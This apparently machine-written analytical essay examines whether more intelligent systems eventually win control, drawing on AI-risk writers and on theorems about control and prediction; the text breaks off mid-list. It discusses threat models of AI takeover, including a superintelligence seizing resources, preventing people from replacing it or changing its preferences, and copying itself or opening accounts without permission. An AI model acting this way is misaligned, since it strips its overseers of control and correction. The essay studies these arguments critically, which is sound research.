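# Whether greater intelligence wins control of the environment in the long run, and when a less intelligent system can win first

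## What does it mean to say that intelligence wins in the long run?

Many arguments about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) depend on the claim that when two systems pursue incompatible goals, the more intelligent one eventually controls their shared environment. The usual example is humans, whose choices largely determine where gorillas and ants can live, even though gorillas are stronger than people and ants outnumber them. The essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented* applies the claim to superintelligence, meaning a system far more intelligent than any human in nearly every field. It argues that once such a system plans, persuades and coordinates better than people do, it gains the leverage to take over crucial resources and institutions, and human preferences stop mattering because nobody can enforce them.

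In 2019 the machine-learning researcher David Krueger questioned whether intelligence deserves special emphasis. He wrote that humanity might fall to something "grey goo"-like. Grey goo is a hypothetical swarm of self-replicating machines, too simple to call intelligent, that turn whatever surrounds them into copies of themselves. Krueger had in mind a similar AI, whose policy (the rule that maps what it senses to what it does next) fits conditions on Earth so well that the AI needs no planning and no model of the world. He regarded intelligence as "just one salient feature" of what lets one life-form outcompete another. Speed of copying, speed of reaction and physical reach could matter too. Rohin Shah replied that intelligence is the trait AI developers are trying to increase, but their focus on it doesn't make it the only trait that wins contests.

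The two positions are compatible. Krueger worries about something that might happen before the long run arrives, and a claim about the long run doesn't rule that out.

### Growth rates and head starts

The idea of a long-run winner comes from how computer scientists compare methods, by how fast the number of steps grows as the task grows. Suppose one method of processing a list of n items takes 100n steps and another takes n² steps. With 10 items, the 100n method takes 1,000 steps and the n² method takes 100. With 100 items, both take 10,000. The 100n method is ten times faster with 1,000 items and ten thousand times faster with a million, and the gap keeps widening as the list grows.

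The 100n method has an *asymptotic advantage*, one that grows without limit as time or scale increases and so eventually outweighs any fixed handicap. The 100 is a *constant factor*, a fixed multiple that does not change the long-run trend. If it were a million instead, the same method would still win, but only for lists longer than a million items. Someone whose lists never exceed 50 items gains nothing from the asymptotic advantage.

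The claim that intelligence wins in the long run means that a more intelligent system eventually outgrows any less intelligent rival, however large the rival's head start. The more intelligent system chooses better actions, so it gains more from what it has and uses those gains to choose and act on a larger scale. On this view, a thousandfold lead in numbers or territory is a constant factor, which delays the outcome but does not prevent it. Constant factors still determine what happens first, however, and the claim does not specify how large they are.

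Sceptics of AI can make the same mistake. Some argue from complexity theory that AI will never do much better than people at real-world tasks, because the resources needed to solve many problems grow so steeply with the size of the problem. *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies that this argument ignores constant factors, the extra resources an AI could use, and the cases where a small advantage in intelligence brings a disproportionately large benefit. Neither side can predict what will happen this century from an asymptotic argument without numbers.

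### Intelligence, control and resources

No definition of intelligence is generally accepted. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) examines six candidates: IQ scores, complex problem solving, reward maximization, adaptation to the environment, efficient learning, and prediction. Chen borrows a standard from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that there is no clear-cut answer to whether a definition of a concept like this is right, but that we can ask whether it is more useful for inquiry than its rivals. To be useful for studying who wins, a definition has to let an observer measure intelligence without first looking at who won.

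Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that answers the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a chess opponent or a maze. Their formal measure is a weighted sum of the total reward the agent can expect in each environment that a computer program could describe. Simpler environments get more weight, and each extra bit in the shortest program that describes an environment halves its weight. Since they also cap the total reward in any one environment at 1, an environment whose shortest description is 20 bits long can add at most about a millionth to an agent's score. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program, so a practical test could only approximate it.

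By this measure, Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores lower than a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have brought it reward. The simple program earns a little reward in almost every environment, whereas Deep Blue can only play chess. Deep Blue would still easily beat it at chess, so by this standard a less intelligent system can reliably beat a more intelligent one in a contest that suits it.

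The weights are open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, as a reason for the weights. Legg and Hutter concede that the ranking of two agents can depend on the reference computer, the machine on which they count program length, though they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent systems. The objection to the weights has some force for struggles on Earth, because the situations that matter there need not be the ones with short programs.

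The measure also ignores how much computation an agent needs, which is a larger gap for anyone interested in races. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) point out in *Measuring Intelligence through Games* that two agents whose behavior is identical in theory get identical scores, even if one needs infinitely more computation to choose and so would never act. Legg and Hutter left resource limits out of the definition on purpose, calling them "superfluous, or wrong" there. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it *more* intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller.

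Schaul and colleagues prefer to give every agent the same amount of time. The agent chooses how much of that time to use for learning, announces once that it is ready, and then receives its average reward over the attempts it completes in the time left. They reject weighting performance by the resources an agent consumes, because a "hyperactive" agent that acts extremely fast and at random could multiply a tiny reward into a large score. That is also a problem for a proposal that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made in October 2008. *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* summarizes the proposal as dividing optimization power (roughly, the ability to bring about the outcomes one prefers) by the resources needed, or by the prior optimization that went into the system, to get intelligence. Simple division might rank a bacterium above a person, because the bacterium achieves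 little but uses almost no resources.

A fixed budget avoids this and suggests the definition of intelligence that best fits the question. *Intelligence* is how well a system chooses actions that achieve goals across many situations, with given resources and information. *Resources* are what a system can act with apart from its skill at choosing: matter, energy, copies of itself, computing power, access and allies. *Control* is how far a system can steer its surroundings into the states it selects, despite disturbance and opposition. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, made much the same distinction when he defined intelligence as only "the computational part" of the ability to achieve goals in the world, a definition that Legg and Hutter quote.

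Computing power is hard to classify under this scheme. If a program chose better moves because it ran on a thousand times as many chips, most people would call it smarter, and it would score higher on the original Legg-Hutter measure. Under the definition with fixed resources, the improvement counts as a gain in resources. If an AI overwhelmed humanity through sheer volume of computation, part of its victory would then be due to resources, which makes "intelligence wins" a narrower claim than it is in conversation. Resources can also be hard to compare. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence* observes that a thing is a resource only if using it has an opportunity cost, and that this depends on the goal. Two rivals with different goals may therefore have no common scale for comparing their resources.

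Ordinary talk doesn't separate these ideas. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* moves within a few sentences from an agent that is "smarter and better organized" to "the stronger party" to a system "more capable than us at holding power". Being smarter is a matter of intelligence, but better organization may come from intelligence or from numbers and allies that have nothing to do with it. A system that is better at holding power will hold power more or less by definition, so describing it that way leaves little to argue for.

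Careful definitions of intelligence can also include control. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide the work of intelligence into predicting the world and steering it. Matthan (2025), in *Humans risk becoming tools in the hands of AI systems*, explains steering as carrying out the actions that lead to a chosen outcome, which is very nearly what control means. Prediction is easier to separate from control. The book's companion page, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, notes that a forecaster can be scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what turned out to be true, and that score requires no opponent. Chen's preferred definition is mixed in the same way as Yudkowsky and Soares's. It combines accurate prediction with the ability to benefit from the predictions, and if two systems make the same forecast, the one with more resources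 may benefit more.

### The circularity problem

If "intelligent" means "having whatever it takes to win", the claim that the more intelligent system always wins is true by definition and gives no information about the world. The pseudonymous writer XiXiDu made this objection in *The Futility of Intelligence*. A prediction that an AI will seize power through superior intelligence fits exactly the same outcomes if "intelligence" is replaced with "magic".

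A reply under the essay gives a case where "intelligence" does explain something. Saying that General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent is informative, since it rules out overwhelming numbers, better weapons and luck, which were other possible explanations. But the claim also needs evidence from outside the battles. Another commenter imagines a general who wins four evenly matched fights in a row and credits his own genius, though one in sixteen equally competent generals would have that record by chance. Other evidence might be his skill at war games or what other generals thought of his tactics.

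The same difficulty came up under a post by Alex Flint about Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. One participant suggested that a pattern able to take over the grid might be less intelligent than the patterns it defeated, because it could carry ready-made solutions to hard problems of military strategy. Another asked how anyone could call the loser more intelligent if the winner reliably outcompetes it. The reply was that the winner might be better at force or manipulation but worse at most other tasks. For instance, it might contain an arrangement of moving cells, found by brute-force search, that happens to break through defensive barriers but is useful for nothing else.

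That answer seems right, and the Legg-Hutter measure makes it precise. A contest for control is one of the infinitely many environments the measure covers. If the shortest description of that contest is 20 bits or longer, an agent that fails in it loses at most about a millionth of the possible score. Legg and Hutter say explicitly that a less intelligent agent can succeed where a more intelligent one fails. In one of their examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn. "Yes" wins the player each of the first twelve notes, but on the thirteenth, unknown to the player, it gets the player shot. The intelligent player says "Yes" and dies, while a less intelligent one who never noticed the pattern may say "No" and live. Legg and Hutter also remark that if survival or number of offspring were the test, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

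Whether a victory by grey goo counts against the long-run claim depends on whether the competitor is the goo or the engineers who designed it. The participant who argued that a dim pattern could win distinguished the intelligence a device shows in new situations from the intelligence needed to design it. Grey goo might have almost no intelligence of its own and still be the work of brilliant engineers. But if the goo consumes the engineers too, it is hard to credit them with the win.

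To avoid circularity, the claim has to measure intelligence separately from the contest for control. Two systems are first tested on a wide range of tasks unrelated to their conflict, with equal computing time and equal information. They then compete for control, each with whatever resources it has. The claim is that the higher scorer will end up in control, given enough time, however large the other's head start. This is not true by definition, and it could be false.

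### The limit, the first win and whether it lasts

Even in this form, the claim covers only one of three questions: who wins in the limit, who wins first, and whether the first win is permanent. An example from Legg and Hutter shows how the answers can differ. One agent quickly finds how to earn a reward of 0.9 in every cycle and sticks to it. Another explores for 80 cycles, earning an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles, the first agent has 90 points and the second has 36.

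The explorer wins in the long run because it gains a tenth of a point on its rival in every cycle from the 81st onward. It catches up at cycle 640, when both have 576 points. This is the *crossover time*, when a faster-growing competitor draws level with one that started with more. The settled agent is ahead until then, and whether that lead wins it the game depends on the rules. If the game ends when an agent reaches 500 points, the settled agent wins in cycle 556, eight cycles before the explorer would have got there. If the target is 600 points, the explorer wins in cycle 664, and the settled agent would have needed until cycle 667.

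The finishing score represents a *decisive threshold*, the level of resources or control beyond which no rival can dislodge a competitor. If the early leader reaches such a threshold, the result is *lock-in*, an outcome that later competitors cannot reverse, however capable they are. If no such threshold exists, the explorer eventually overtakes the early leader.

A person can consistently believe that intelligence wins in the long run and that a mindless replicator could win first, permanently, by destroying everything from which a more intelligent rival might arise. The long-run claim is about what would happen if the contest continued, and the replicator would have ended it. Someone else might accept the replicator's early win but expect intelligent survivors to retake the planet. The long-run claim may also be wrong. If extra intelligence stops adding control beyond some point, the more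 intelligent side has only a constant-factor advantage, and a rival with enough resources could stay ahead of it indefinitely.

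## Why would the more intelligent system end up in control?

People who warn about AI often get from intelligence to control very quickly. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments people make in public about AI risk, found four speakers who argue that humans will be unable to control a far more intelligent AI because it can predict and exploit them. That leaves out how good predictions turn into factories, money or armies. A fuller version of the argument has four steps:

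1. A more intelligent system chooses better actions, so it gets more out of each unit of resources.
2. It reinvests the surplus, so a small edge compounds.
3. It finds new kinds of action, such as new technologies, that a rival cannot match with more of the old resources.
4. It can use its intelligence to acquire resources, speed and copies of itself, whereas resources, speed and copies do not produce intelligence by themselves.

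Most proponents rely on one or two of these steps. Efficiency alone would not be enough, because a system that gets twice as much from each unit of resources still loses to an otherwise similar rival with three times as many units.

### More from the same resources

Chess shows the effect of better choices clearly because both players start with the same pieces. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has studied the dangers of superintelligence for two decades. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who compares the world to a larger chessboard on which machines may one day make better moves than people.

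*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* (2026) argues that an AI would only have to be slightly but consistently better than people at most things. Its example, using rounded numbers, is the team video game Dota 2. An average player has a rating of about 2,000, the best have about 14,000, and each extra 1,500 points triples the odds that a player's team wins. The best player's 12,000-point advantage therefore triples the odds eight times in an otherwise average game, to 6,561 to 1. The essay suggests the real odds are probably longer, because top players have trained away the mistakes that a weaker opponent could exploit.

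The Dota example doesn't fit the thesis very well, because odds of 6,561 to 1 are not a slight edge. Every game also starts level, so the example can't show whether skill overcomes a lead in resources. A betting game makes the point better. Suppose two players bet one coin per round until one of them has everything, and the better player starts with 10 coins against 1,000. If they were equally good, the poorer player would have about a 1% chance of taking everything. If the poorer player wins 51% of rounds, that chance rises to 33%, or to 98% with 100 coins at the start. Giving the rival a million coins instead of 1,000 barely changes the last two figures.

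So a slight edge can overcome a large disadvantage, provided the better player survives the early rounds. But the better player gains only one coin every 50 rounds on average, so winning 1,000 coins takes about 50,000 rounds. The bets also have to stay small. If the richer player could force the better one to stake all 10 coins at once, the better player would lose them all 49% of the time.

Intelligence may not give even this much of an edge outside games. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points to cases where the smarter party has not taken over, such as elephants not ruling gnats. Among humans, people with an IQ of 130 tend to earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people with an average IQ, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world". *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries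 Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of leaders of ordinary ability who inherit an autocratic state. They can force through sweeping changes while understanding little about economics or public health, because they command the state's budgets, personnel and coercive institutions.

One reply is that people are too similar in intelligence for comparisons among them to show much. Grace answers that human differences are not small by the standard of chess ratings. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 points apart, while guesses at the gap between amateur play and random moves range from 400 to 2,800 points. The autocrat is weaker evidence, since he starts with the resources, and a less intelligent leader staying ahead for a while is consistent with the long-run claim.

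Grace also asks how much room there is to improve on human performance. No machine can beat a careful human at tic-tac-toe, and if forks are already 95% as good as they can be, a genius can improve them only slightly. Grace notes that contests usually leave more room, because a competitor only has to be better than its opponent. Limited room for improvement is therefore a weaker objection to claims about control, which rivals compete for, than to claims about how much wealth or knowledge AI will create.

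### Reinvesting the surplus

A system's advantage grows if it can use its gains to become smarter. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky later analyzed this process as "cognitive reinvestment". In *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argue that once an AI is as skilled as its makers at designing AI, each improvement raises the intelligence that makes the next one. They think the AI might quickly surpass humanity in harvesting resources, manufacturing, scientific discovery, social aptitude and strategy.

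The loop accelerates only if each improvement makes the next one easy enough to find. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* objects that finding an improvement might take more computation and time than the improvement is worth, in which case a rational AI would get better sensors or pursue its goal directly instead. Grace notes that technology already helps people improve technology, so the existence of a feedback loop doesn't show how fast it will run. In the proponents' favor, a developer has to discover a better program only once and can then copy it easily. But running the copies still takes chips and electricity, and later discoveries may be harder than earlier ones.

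The system also has to keep what it earns. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) discusses an imaginary company called UberTool, which uses its own tools to build better tools until it can "take over the world". Grace expects moderately superhuman AI systems to behave less like UberTool and more like ordinary workers. Selling their labor would let them use everything society has already built, whereas a private stock of technology would start from almost nothing. If the payments go to the systems' owners, the surplus compounds for the owners. But this holds only while human institutions keep working. An AI that could open accounts, hire people or copy itself without permission would keep some of the proceeds.

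The philosopher Nick Land took the idea of reinvestment furthest, claiming that an intelligence that uses itself to improve itself will outcompete one that directs itself at any other goal. He was arguing against the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom states as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Some aims, such as self-preservation, efficiency and acquiring resources, help with almost any goal. Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys* quotes Land as saying that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes".

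*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) turns this into an argument about competition. An AI that wants only paperclips has to keep translating between its changing understanding of physics and a human-scale idea of bent wire. It also has to reject changes to its motives that would make it more competitive. A rival that wants only more intelligence doesn't have to do either.

The usual reply is that the paperclip-maker can do science and gather computing power first and make paperclips later. The essay grants this but argues that the extra goal would still be a disadvantage under competition. The size of that disadvantage is unclear. A patient paperclip-maker reinvests as much as its rival does, except for the resources it uses to preserve its goal. The definition of a paperclip doesn't get longer as an AI grows, so those resources could shrink to almost nothing as a share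 of the whole. The advantage Land claims for the rival would then not be asymptotic. But an impatient AI that uses half its surplus to make paperclips every year grows more slowly than one that uses none.

### New kinds of action

Greater intelligence could let a system take new kinds of action that make its rival's wealth useless. If intelligence only made the system better at what its rival already does, a rich enough rival could hold out for a very long time. In *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky describes the world of five million years ago as an arms race between predators and prey. When one species evolved shells, another evolved a way to crack them, and no species won outright. Humans had no armor, claws or venom, yet they went on to make steel, manipulate DNA and walk on the Moon, which no other animal could have done by evolving sharper claws.

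MIRI asks readers to picture a superintelligence as at least a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, making about two hundred years of progress every week. It expects such a nation to defeat humanity for the same reason that a modern army would defeat one from the eleventh century. A small modern force could run out of ammunition against a large enough army, but no number of swordsmen could reach a bomber at 10,000 meters. The argument depends on technology like the bomber, which makes the other side's numbers irrelevant instead of just making its victory more difficult.

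There are limits to how fast such technology can arrive. MIRI concedes that thinking ten thousand times faster would not make invention ten thousand times faster, because tests take time. Heninger and Johnson argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that no intelligence can predict chaotic systems far ahead.

### The human precedent

Human history is the main evidence that intelligence opens up new kinds of action, but this evidence is less clear than it looks. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) considers the popular argument that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, and calls it "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees, for example, are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

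Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but don't have much more control over their environment, perhaps because they don't reinvest what they gain. A clever chimpanzee may find more food, but its group doesn't use the surplus to build up a stock of tools that each generation improves. Lack of time can't explain the result, since the ancestors of chimpanzees and mice shared the planet for millions of years. If the lack of reinvestment does explain it, extra intelligence may bring little control until a species passes some threshold or gains another ability as well.

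That other ability may be culture. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob has more power because of the discoveries people have made since Alice's time, and because banks, messaging and other systems let huge numbers of people coordinate. Carlsmith, citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, says that a single human without tools or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

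The same reasoning applies to inventions. Grace writes that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, a scientist of almost mythical ability, among them. Anyone who expects an AI somewhat smarter than one person to outdo such a project is, in Grace's words, "off by a factor of about a hundred thousand".

Proponents can accept most of this. As Grace agrees, culture is largely a store of what earlier minds worked out, and an AI could absorb much of it from the internet. She guesses that AI systems would be better than people at learning from this store and at coordinating, which might put them in an even stronger position than their individual intelligence suggests. Carlsmith notes that artificial agents can also form groups and build technology, and MIRI's nation of scientists is already a society. The culture objection is therefore strong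 against one AI slightly smarter than a person and much weaker against a million of them. But if a million copies are necessary, the argument attributes to intelligence an advantage that comes partly from numbers.

Carlsmith thinks a more important difference is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas humans will control much of how they build AI systems and what power they give them. Grace argues that what people can do with society's knowledge depends on whether others employ them, pay them and listen to them, and that humans may deny AI systems these opportunities.

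### Can resources buy intelligence?

Yudkowsky argues that money, weapons and influence all came from minds. People say that intelligence is no match for a gun, he writes, "as if guns had grown on trees". To those who ask where an AI would get money, he replies that early humans had none either and had to invent it. He makes the same point about charisma, which also comes from the brain. On this view, a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way to get the funds and allies it lacked, but wealth alone would not produce intelligence.

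The reply explains where guns came from, but a person can fire a gun without being able to invent one. A system can also be fast without being intelligent. Carlsmith recounts Bostrom's comparison in *Superintelligence* between neurons, which fire at most hundreds of times a second, and a modern processor, which can run at about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times as fast. But a simple program on that processor runs at the same clock speed as a highly intelligent one.

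Resources can also buy intelligence. Rulers hire advisers and companies hire engineers. MIRI itself observes that an AI can sometimes be given ten times as much computing power just by connecting ten times as many graphics processors, the chips that run most AI. The claim that resources don't produce intelligence "by themselves" is still true, because somebody has to decide what to buy. But the buyer may need far less judgment than the people or machines they hire, as long as they have enough to hire well.

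Buying intelligence helps the buyer only if it works for them. Grace describes AI systems as untrustworthy employees, since people can't yet verify their values. She expects this to slow AI's rise, because employers may prefer people with simpler tools. MIRI goes further and concludes that nobody who built a superintelligence with present methods could control it.

If the purchase does work, the buyer and the tools together form the more intelligent system, so greater intelligence still wins, though the winner may be human. In Grace's example, an AI artist in 2022 would have been much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a human artist of 2022 who used AI image tools. A reader commented on her essay that an AI working with another AI would beat a human working with an AI, because the human would be a "third wheel". That seems right for decisions that take seconds.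 When a decision takes months, the delay of consulting a tool matters much less, just as using a calculator barely slows a large financial decision.

Grace argues that the standard case for AI catastrophe would also predict that corporations take over the world, because they pursue goals, hire thousands of skilled people and can do things no individual can. Carlsmith argues that corporations differ from AI because human abilities limit them and human values guide them. Grace accepts that there may be an explanation of this kind, but says that the argument about AI then has to include it, since intelligence and goals alone would not be enough to predict a takeover.

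Copying has also produced intelligence at least once. The earliest living things had no minds, and billions of years of reproduction, mutation and selection turned some of their descendants into people. Other replicators that vary might do the same, though grey goo that copied itself perfectly never would. A commenter on *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* imagines huge numbers of simple agents that reproduce using very few resources, mutate quickly and steal useful mechanisms from their competitors. Such agents might beat very smart ones by being "fast, numerous, and varied", much as ants thrive by fitting their surroundings closely. The author replies that ants are not competing to rule the universe, and that if they were, people could change their environment faster than they could adapt. This is a fair answer about ants, which evolve slowly, but it doesn't address the agents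 in the comment, which would adapt quickly by design.

### What the argument needs in the long run

Grace uses two rivals, Charlotte and David, to explain what she finds missing. The long-run claim requires Charlotte, who is more intelligent, to gain on David even while he has more money, allies and other resources. Whoever has more control today may tend to have still more tomorrow, but that would not imply that Charlotte gains on David. Grace knows of no theoretical reason to expect that she would.

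Better choices, reinvestment and invention would explain why Charlotte ends up in control if her edge lasted as both rivals grew, but it might not last. David could copy her inventions or hire people as clever as she is, and she could run out of easy improvements. Grace imagines a future in which "incredible virtual prosecutors meet incredible virtual defense attorneys" and everything stays as it was. Charlotte's advantage is asymptotic only if her resources keep growing faster than David's by a margin that doesn't shrink to zero as both expand, or if she keeps finding kinds of action that his resources cannot counter.

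The contest also has to last long enough for the difference in growth to overcome David's head start. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a line from Bostrom's book saying that an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences. A less intelligent leader can have the same motive to stop its successors, and David could act on it while he is still ahead.

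## What has been proved about how much control intelligence can buy?

Nobody has proved that Charlotte would gain on David. But there are theorems about parts of their contest, such as how much a controller can do with what it observes and how much memory it takes to outguess an opponent. These theorems support a long-run advantage for intelligence less often than one might expect.

### Information and feedback

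A heater with a thermostat controls a room better than one on a timer because it responds to the temperature. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd (2000) worked out how much such feedback can improve control. They treat control as the removal of entropy, which is uncertainty about a system's state, measured in bits. A coin equally likely to show heads or tails has one bit of entropy, and one certain to show heads has none.

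Their theorem compares a closed-loop controller, which observes the system before acting, with an open-loop controller, which acts blind:

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

ΔH(closed) is the entropy removed by a controller that observes the system, and ΔH(open) is the most entropy that any action taken without observing the system can remove. The mutual information, I(X;C), is the number of bits the controller C gains about the system's initial state X.

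Suppose a switch is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, and a controller can either flip it or leave it alone. If the controller acts without looking, the switch is still equally likely to be at 0 or 1 afterwards. If the controller looks first and flips the switch only when it is at 1, the switch always ends at 0. The one bit the controller learned has reduced the uncertainty about the switch's position by one bit. With a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, the controller learns only 0.53 bits. The switch then ends at 0 in 90% of cases, which reduces the uncertainty by 0.53 bits.

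Touchette and Lloyd explain the reason for the limit most clearly in a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), where they treat an observing controller as a set of blind controllers, one for each possible sensor reading. The reading reduces the uncertainty by I(X;C) on average, and the blind action that follows can remove at most ΔH(open) more.

A controller can gain far more than one bit of control per bit of information, so the common summary "one bit of information buys at most one bit of control" is misleading. For the theorem to hold in general, ΔH(open) has to be the most that a blind action could remove from *any* starting distribution, including ones the controller never faces. Suppose a 50-bit password protects a store of a million random bits, and entering the password wipes the store. A controller that makes one blind guess removes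 about a billionth of a bit on average, while one that has seen the password, and so has 50 bits of information, removes a million bits. The inequality still holds, but only because a blind guess would also remove a million bits if the password were certain to match it.

The available actions matter as much as the information. If the controller also had a reset button that set the switch to 0 from either position, it could remove the whole bit without looking. Touchette and Lloyd note that their example requires information only because flipping a switch never merges two states into one. A machine that turns everything it touches into the same thing works like the reset button, so it can impose a lot of order on its surroundings without observing anything.

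A controller has to keep observing a system that keeps producing new uncertainty. Touchette and Lloyd's example is the logistic map, a one-line equation that behaves chaotically at some settings, so that small errors grow at every step. If errors double at each step whatever the controller does, it has to gather at least one bit per step to stop the uncertainty from growing, however cleverly it uses its readings.

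These results don't show that intelligence has a long-run advantage. The inequality has no term for how well a controller chooses, so two controllers with the same sensors and actions have the same limit on how much entropy they can remove. If the less intelligent one already removes 90% of what is possible, the more intelligent one can remove at most a ninth more than that. A more intelligent system might learn to observe more useful things or invent something like the reset button, but the theorem gives no rate at which it would do so. Removing entropy also isn't the same as success. A controller that always leaves the switch at 1 when its owner wanted 0 removes as much entropy as one that always leaves it at 0, and Touchette and Lloyd describe the ability to limit entropy only as a prerequisite for control.

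### Outguessing an opponent

Unlike a switch, a rival tries to defeat its controller. The simplest such contest is matching pennies, in which two players each show 0 or 1 at the same time. The guesser wins the round if the numbers match, and the hider wins if they differ. A hider who chooses each number by flipping a fair coin wins half the rounds on average, however intelligent the guesser is. The guesser can expect to win more than half only if the hider's moves follow some rule.

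Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, studied repeated games in which both players must use machines with limited memory. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Its current state determines its move, and that state and the opponent's move determine its next state. Each player chooses a machine before the game, at random if they like, and the machines then play forever. Each player's score is their average payoff over all rounds.

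If the guesser's machine is large enough, it wins almost every round. Ben-Porath's method is roughly to list every machine the hider could have, assume the hider has the first one, and play the best reply to it. When the guesser loses a round, it rules out that machine and moves to the next. Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, counts n²ⁿ⁺¹ × 2ⁿ possible machines with n states, or about 10²⁴ for a hider with ten states. Makarov also found a shorter method that ignores what the hider would do after winning a round, since those moves don't matter if the guesser keeps winning. About 2ⁿ states, multiplied by some power of n, are enough to beat every n-state machine, and no guesser can do this with many fewer than 2ⁿ.

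Ben-Porath's main theorem shows that if the guesser's size grows more slowly than exponentially with the hider's, the guesser's advantage shrinks to nothing as both machines grow, even if the guesser has n¹⁰⁰ states to the hider's n. The hider's defense is to flip a coin n times before the game and build a machine that repeats those results forever. This machine needs only n states, one for each place in the sequence. The guesser needs about 2ⁿ states to keep track of which of the 2ⁿ possible sequences it is facing.

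For instance, suppose the hider has 1,000 states and repeats a sequence of 1,000 coin flips, while the guesser has a million states. Whichever state the guesser is in when the sequence restarts, its chance of guessing at least 600 flips correctly is about 1.4 in ten billion, so the chance that at least one of the million states would do so well is less than 1 in 7,000. The guesser therefore almost certainly never wins 60% of the rounds in any repetition, even though it has a thousand times as many states as the hider and sees the same sequence over and over.

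Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, showed that a guesser with about 1.999ⁿ states already wins nearly every round, so there is no sudden jump at the 2ⁿ threshold. They left open how well a guesser does with smaller sizes, such as 1.5ⁿ, and noted that nobody has fully worked out how many rounds the larger machine needs before it starts winning. Earlier work had shown that a guesser with unlimited memory wins almost everything if the game lasts much longer than n log n rounds, and Neyman had conjectured that it gains almost nothing in much shorter games.

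The exponential lead in Ben-Porath's theorem is counted in states, and a small memory can have a huge number of them. A computer with 1,000 bits (125 bytes) of rewritable memory has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states. A cheap calculator could record the hider's thousand coin flips and then predict every repetition. The hider holds the same flips in its fixed wiring, so the theorem doesn't mean that a real computer would need astronomically more hardware than its opponent. It does show that a large lead can give almost no advantage until it crosses a threshold.

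More computing power seems to give a much larger advantage in *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* (2008), where Bill Hibbard has two computer programs play the same game. He proves that for any limit on the hider's computing time, some guesser eventually wins every round. After n rounds, the guesser runs every possible hider program up to n bits long, discards those that don't fit the moves so far, and copies the next move of the first program left on its list. A wrong program stays on the list only as long as its moves match the hider's. The same method with the outputs reversed produces a hider that escapes every guesser with limited computing time.

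This doesn't contradict Ben-Porath, because Hibbard's winner has enough computing power to simulate all its possible opponents, which is an exponential lead. The number of programs to check roughly doubles with each round. By round 400 it could exceed 10¹²⁰, Lloyd's estimate of the maximum number of elementary operations the universe can have performed in its history.

Hibbard also ran experiments on a realistic scale. Two programs started with equal-sized tables of each other's past behavior. The winner of each round got a larger table and the loser a smaller one. Over a broad range of settings, one side eventually took all the computing resources and kept them. When Hibbard made the programs play at random more often, neither side kept all the resources. The lasting victories depended on the rule that gave resources to the winner, so they are evidence for the power of reinvestment as much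 as of prediction.

In all of these games the winner has more memory or more computing time. Under the definition that holds resources fixed, the winner wins through resources, and no one has shown that it makes better choices with the resources it has. Hibbard remarks that a better algorithm often works like extra computing power in practice, which is plausible, but his proof doesn't cover it. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021) later proposed rating a program's intelligence by how fast the running times of the opponents it defeats grow. Some of its scales ignore constant factors, so they might suit a claim about the long run but would not reflect a thousandfold head start.

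### Programs that are nearly as good as any other

Marcus Hutter, who devised the universal measure of intelligence with Legg, proved in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002) that a single program can solve any well-defined problem almost as fast as the best method for it, without being told what that method is. If a more intelligent system has an asymptotic advantage, it should be able to find methods that leave its rival further and further behind, and Hutter's result is close to the opposite of that for well-defined problems.

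The program starts with a correct but possibly slow way to solve the problem, and it divides its computing time among three jobs:

- It spends 10% of its time going through all possible mathematical proofs, looking for proofs that some other program always gives the same answers within a stated time.
- It spends another 10% working out how long each of those programs could take on the input at hand.
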